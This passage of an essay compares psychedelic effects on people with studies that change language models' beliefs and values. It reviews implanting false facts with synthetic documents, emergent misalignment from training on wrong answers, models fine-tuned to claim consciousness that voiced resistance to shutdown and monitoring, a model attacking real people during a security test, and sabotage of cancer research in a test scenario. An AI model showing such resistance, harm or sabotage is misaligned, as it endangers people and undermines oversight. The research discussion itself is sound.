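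Documents can also determine which value a model learns from the same examples. In a toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about their intended values. One model's documents explained a set of cheese preferences as support for affordable products, and the other's explained the same preferences as support for American products. The researchers then fine-tuned both models identically to have those preferences, and each model applied the value from its own documents more widely.

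This experiment resembles the study proposed earlier, in which people would discuss different ideas before taking the same drug. Its results suggest that what a model has learned can influence what it comes to value. But the researchers could produce either value by choosing the documents, so learning more did not push the models towards any particular value.

### Models that claim to be conscious

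The closest parallel to the psychedelic studies is *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that such training led models to express sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, so the change was clearer in what they said they wanted than in what they did.

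The model probably did not have to believe it was conscious to express these preferences, although it looks as if a new belief about consciousness produced new values. People who write about conscious beings usually describe them as wanting to survive and be free, so a model that has learned to write as a conscious speaker may express those wishes too. In the same study, an instruction to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect on an ordinary GPT-4.1 than fine-tuning did, even though the instruction changed no weights and asked the model only to pretend.

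### Changing a fact and leaving conduct alone

Other researchers have tried to change what a model believes about one specific fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in the model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they generated articles, textbooks and other documents written as if it were true, then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

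One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether the trained model used this in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told models that they had just been trained on something false, and had a second model argue against the new belief. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, but those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were more fragile.

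A model that sets an oven to 450°F because of a false belief has changed its conduct but not necessarily its aim, since it may still be trying to bake a good cake. This doesn't show whether its other aims stay the same. Slocum and colleagues measured how widely a model applied a belief, how well the belief withstood challenges and how the model represented it internally, none of which measures values. They did find that, as a side effect, models mentioned the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions. They countered this by adding the ordinary web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a tag.

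In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues measured how training a model on false answers affected its conduct on unrelated questions. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong trivia answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on mildly wrong arithmetic, 4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the most wrong arithmetic.

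The models lost little general ability, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly in some cases. So a model's conduct can become much worse while most of its knowledge remains intact. The psychedelic studies lack this kind of check. The models also kept a trace of the correct answers after training. They stated wrong answers to open questions, but still gave the true answers a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

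The researchers then took 12 recent facts that the model already knew and changed them one at a time. For each false version, they trained copies of the model on two sets of answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The researchers removed the instructions and the story before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers. Both kinds of training taught the model to state the false version.

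Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief separately from what a model said by using a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that still represented the original fact as true gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions (*r* = 0.96). One fact, about Pluto, was an exception. Training on answers based on a coherent story usually led the model to represent the false fact as true, and it produced less misalignment than training on the instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1 percent of the time.

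The models whose beliefs changed most changed least in their wider conduct, so beliefs and values do not always change together. A critic could answer that a model which learns to assert what it represents as false has also learned to behave like a liar. That is plausible, but such a model would still have changed its general conduct while keeping its belief about the fact in question.

The result is limited because the two sets of answers differed in wording and the probe measures belief only indirectly. The researchers also tested only two model families, Qwen and Gemma, and did not implant facts with synthetic documents. Repeating the conduct tests on models trained with Slocum's method would show whether a belief implanted this way leaves a model's wider conduct unchanged.

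### Where the comparison with psychedelics fails

The argument from psychedelics to AI depends on brains and trained networks responding to interventions in similar ways. There are several reasons to doubt this analogy, but researchers can test language models directly, which reduces the need for it.

In people who take psychedelics, blissful feelings and a sense of insight predict some of the reported changes and may help to cause them. Whether language models feel anything is an open question, but the text, the weights and the rule for adjusting them are enough to explain how a training step changes their answers. Joint changes in a model's beliefs and conduct therefore don't support theories that a feeling makes an idea seem true or that an experience reveals what matters.

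Training also differs from a drug in where the new content comes from. Psilocybin contains no claims about forests or consciousness, so those ideas must come from the person or the surroundings. Training examples, however, specify which answers to make more likely. Both interventions can affect more than their intended target, but researchers can change one sentence in a set of training documents and train a fresh copy of the model, whereas they can't repeat a person's first dose.

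Self-report also means something different for a language model. When Adrienne says that her priorities changed, she is describing a life she remembers and can observe, even if she is mistaken about the cause. Training can change what a model says about itself as directly as it changes anything else the model says. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that misaligned models' descriptions of themselves may not match their behaviour, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning. The psychedelic studies had a similar problem when people reported more concern for others but did not become more generous. With people, though, researchers can usually assume that there is someone whose concerns the report describes.

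Researchers therefore have to infer a model's values mainly from its conduct, and a model doesn't always act on what it can correctly state. UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test at the institute in July 2026, though those people had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulations. They found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. However, it also often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people were simulated.

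A model's conduct can also depend on which character it is playing. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI in the scenario. The model misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude, even though its weights, and so any knowledge stored in them, were the same. A new name alone would rarely make a human researcher willing to sabotage a cancer study, though people may also behave differently in different roles.
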